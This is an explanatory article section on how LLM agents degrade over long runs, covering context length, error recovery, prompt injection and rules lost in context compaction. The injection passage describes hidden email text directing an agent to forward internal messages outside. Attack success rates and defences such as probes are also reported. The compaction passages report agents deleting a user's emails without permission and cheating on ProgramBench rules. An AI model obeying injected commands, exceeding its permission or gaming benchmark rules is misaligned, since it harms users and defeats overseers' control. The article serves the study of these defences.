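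Tasks that require combining many facts still get harder as the context grows. In the GraphWalks benchmark, the model traces connections through a large network described in the context. According to Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1.

Results on long coding tasks are better. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small models. The researchers triggered summaries at different context sizes between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, so carrying 380,000 tokens did not noticeably hurt these models. It did not clearly help them either, since the agents could reread their files after a summary.

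Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a score of 87.6% on ProgramBench, a program-rebuilding benchmark, and some runs filled the entire million-token context window. The benchmark doesn't include the same tasks at shorter context lengths, so the score can't show how much the long context hurt performance.

### Mistakes that stay in the context

A wrong inference stays in the context, and later thoughts can build on it. Suppose the agent planning the trip home from the concert had wrongly written that the concert was in Bradford. It would have searched for trains from Bradford and received plausible times that didn't reveal the mistake. Failed attempts also stay in the context, and agents may repeat them, as in ReAct's repetition loops.

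An agent can make an error long before the symptoms appear. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. By then, the agent may have taken many steps that depend on the error. The benchmark *ParaRecover* (2026) therefore tests recovery both from an error in the latest round and from several errors spread over earlier rounds.

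If every turn must succeed and each one succeeds with probability p, a run of n turns succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per turn, 100 turns give

```
0.99^100 = 0.37
```

Raising the rate to 99.9% per turn would give 90%. The formula is too pessimistic for most agents because it treats every mistake as final. If an agent makes a mistake with probability e per turn and later corrects a share r of its mistakes, the formula becomes

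```
success = (1 - e × (1 - r))^n
```

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents corrected their own errors in 1,259 runs on computer and web tasks. Two models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. Without outside help, agents corrected 54.8% of 1,202 errors on computer tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors on web tasks. With e = 1% per turn, the success rate over 100 turns would rise from 37% to 64% at the computer-task correction rate and to 51% at the web-task rate. An agent that corrected 90% of its errors would reach 90%.

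In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. Recovery took a median of two steps on computer tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78. On computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%.

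The agent completed the task in 60.0% of runs where it corrected all its errors, compared with 20.6% where it corrected none and 18.0% where it corrected only some. Easier tasks probably make both recovery and completion more likely, so the gap overstates the effect of recovery. A correction in the context may also help the agent recover from later errors. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type.

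Repeating a failed call may work if the error was temporary, such as a server being briefly unavailable. But when such an error appeared in the tool result, five of the six open models tested in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. The researchers then changed how the harness presents errors, for example as a separate note or a new user message. Their error-handling layer improved recovery from explicit errors on one benchmark but had no measurable effect on another.

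A harness can also remove a mistake by going back to an earlier point. Suppose it divides a 100-turn run into ten stages and checks the result of each. If a stage fails, the harness deletes that stage's history and lets the agent try once more. If each turn succeeds 99% of the time, a stage succeeds 90.4% of the time on the first attempt and 99.1% within two. All ten stages then succeed 91% of the time, compared with 37% without checks. The retries add about ten turns on average.

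This calculation assumes that there is a reliable check, such as a good set of software tests, and that the harness can undo the agent's actions. Restoring the agent's files does not reverse a payment, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that in current frameworks, an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint may make the same payment again.

### Commands hidden in observations

Tool results reach the model in the same stream of tokens as the user's instructions. The harness labels them, and the model learns in training to treat them as information, but nothing in the attention mechanism prevents it from following a command in a tool result. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in content that an agent will read.

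Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize an inbox in which one email has hidden text telling the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. Any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed to this kind of attack. A longer run gives an attacker more opportunities because the agent reads more outside text. In an append-only loop, the model also rereads any hidden command before every later action.

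The security company Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Against most models from other companies, the rate was 24 to 53%. These figures come from Anthropic's system card of September 2026. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

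Fixed attacks make a model look more secure than it is, because a real attacker can adapt. Gray Swan also built an automated attacker that practiced on 40 coding scenarios and then made 200 attempts at each one. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models with thinking switched on. The last column adds probes, a safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them.

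| Model | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Real attackers rarely know the exact scenario or get 200 attempts, so success rates in practice should be much lower. A separate filter against misuse for hacking also made the Fable 5.1 agent more vulnerable, because it sent about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack without probes went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

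Attack success rates depend on the attacker and the setting as much as on the model. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. In the September tests, only 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 in graphical interfaces succeeded, and the stronger attacker succeeded mainly in coding.

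Claude Code now combines the probes with a second model that blocks dangerous tool calls by default, so an attack has to get past a check on incoming text and a check on outgoing actions. In 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, 2.6% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without these safeguards and none with them. If both checks miss an attack, permission rules in the harness can still limit the damage because they don't depend on a model's judgment.

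### Rules that disappear in a summary

Compaction can cause the opposite error, in which the agent stops following a legitimate instruction. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue," it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the user's condition.

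*Governance Decay* (2026) tests more directly whether the missing rule is the cause. Seven models never broke a policy while it was in the context, but broke it in 30% of runs after one compaction. The rate was 0% when the summary still contained the policy and 38% when it didn't. The researchers also edited summaries for one model, GLM, which broke the policy 60% of the time when it was missing and never when it was restored. Violations of organization-specific rules rose the most, from 0 to 50%, while violations of general safety norms, which models also learn in training, rose by only 6 points.

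Stronger models lose rules too. ProgramBench forbids copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. Salle and colleagues found that the first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of these three rules, and the tenth dropped 1.93. Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule rarely returns. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, although the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. The lost rules did not explain the cheating in these runs, which began before the first summary.

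The study also examined 269 instructions that users gave Claude Code in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover instructions about what to build from its unfinished code, but a request not to touch a certain folder may exist only in the conversation.

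One remedy is to keep such rules outside the summary. Wang and colleagues used a separate step to extract the user's constraints and append them to the compacted context. More than 90% of the constraints survived, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary methods they tested. Observation masking avoids the problem because it leaves the user's messages in place. A rule in the system message also survives if the harness keeps that message, as Salle and colleagues' harness did. But a model may still break a rule that remains in its context. In the inbox test, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even when the user repeated the condition right after compaction.
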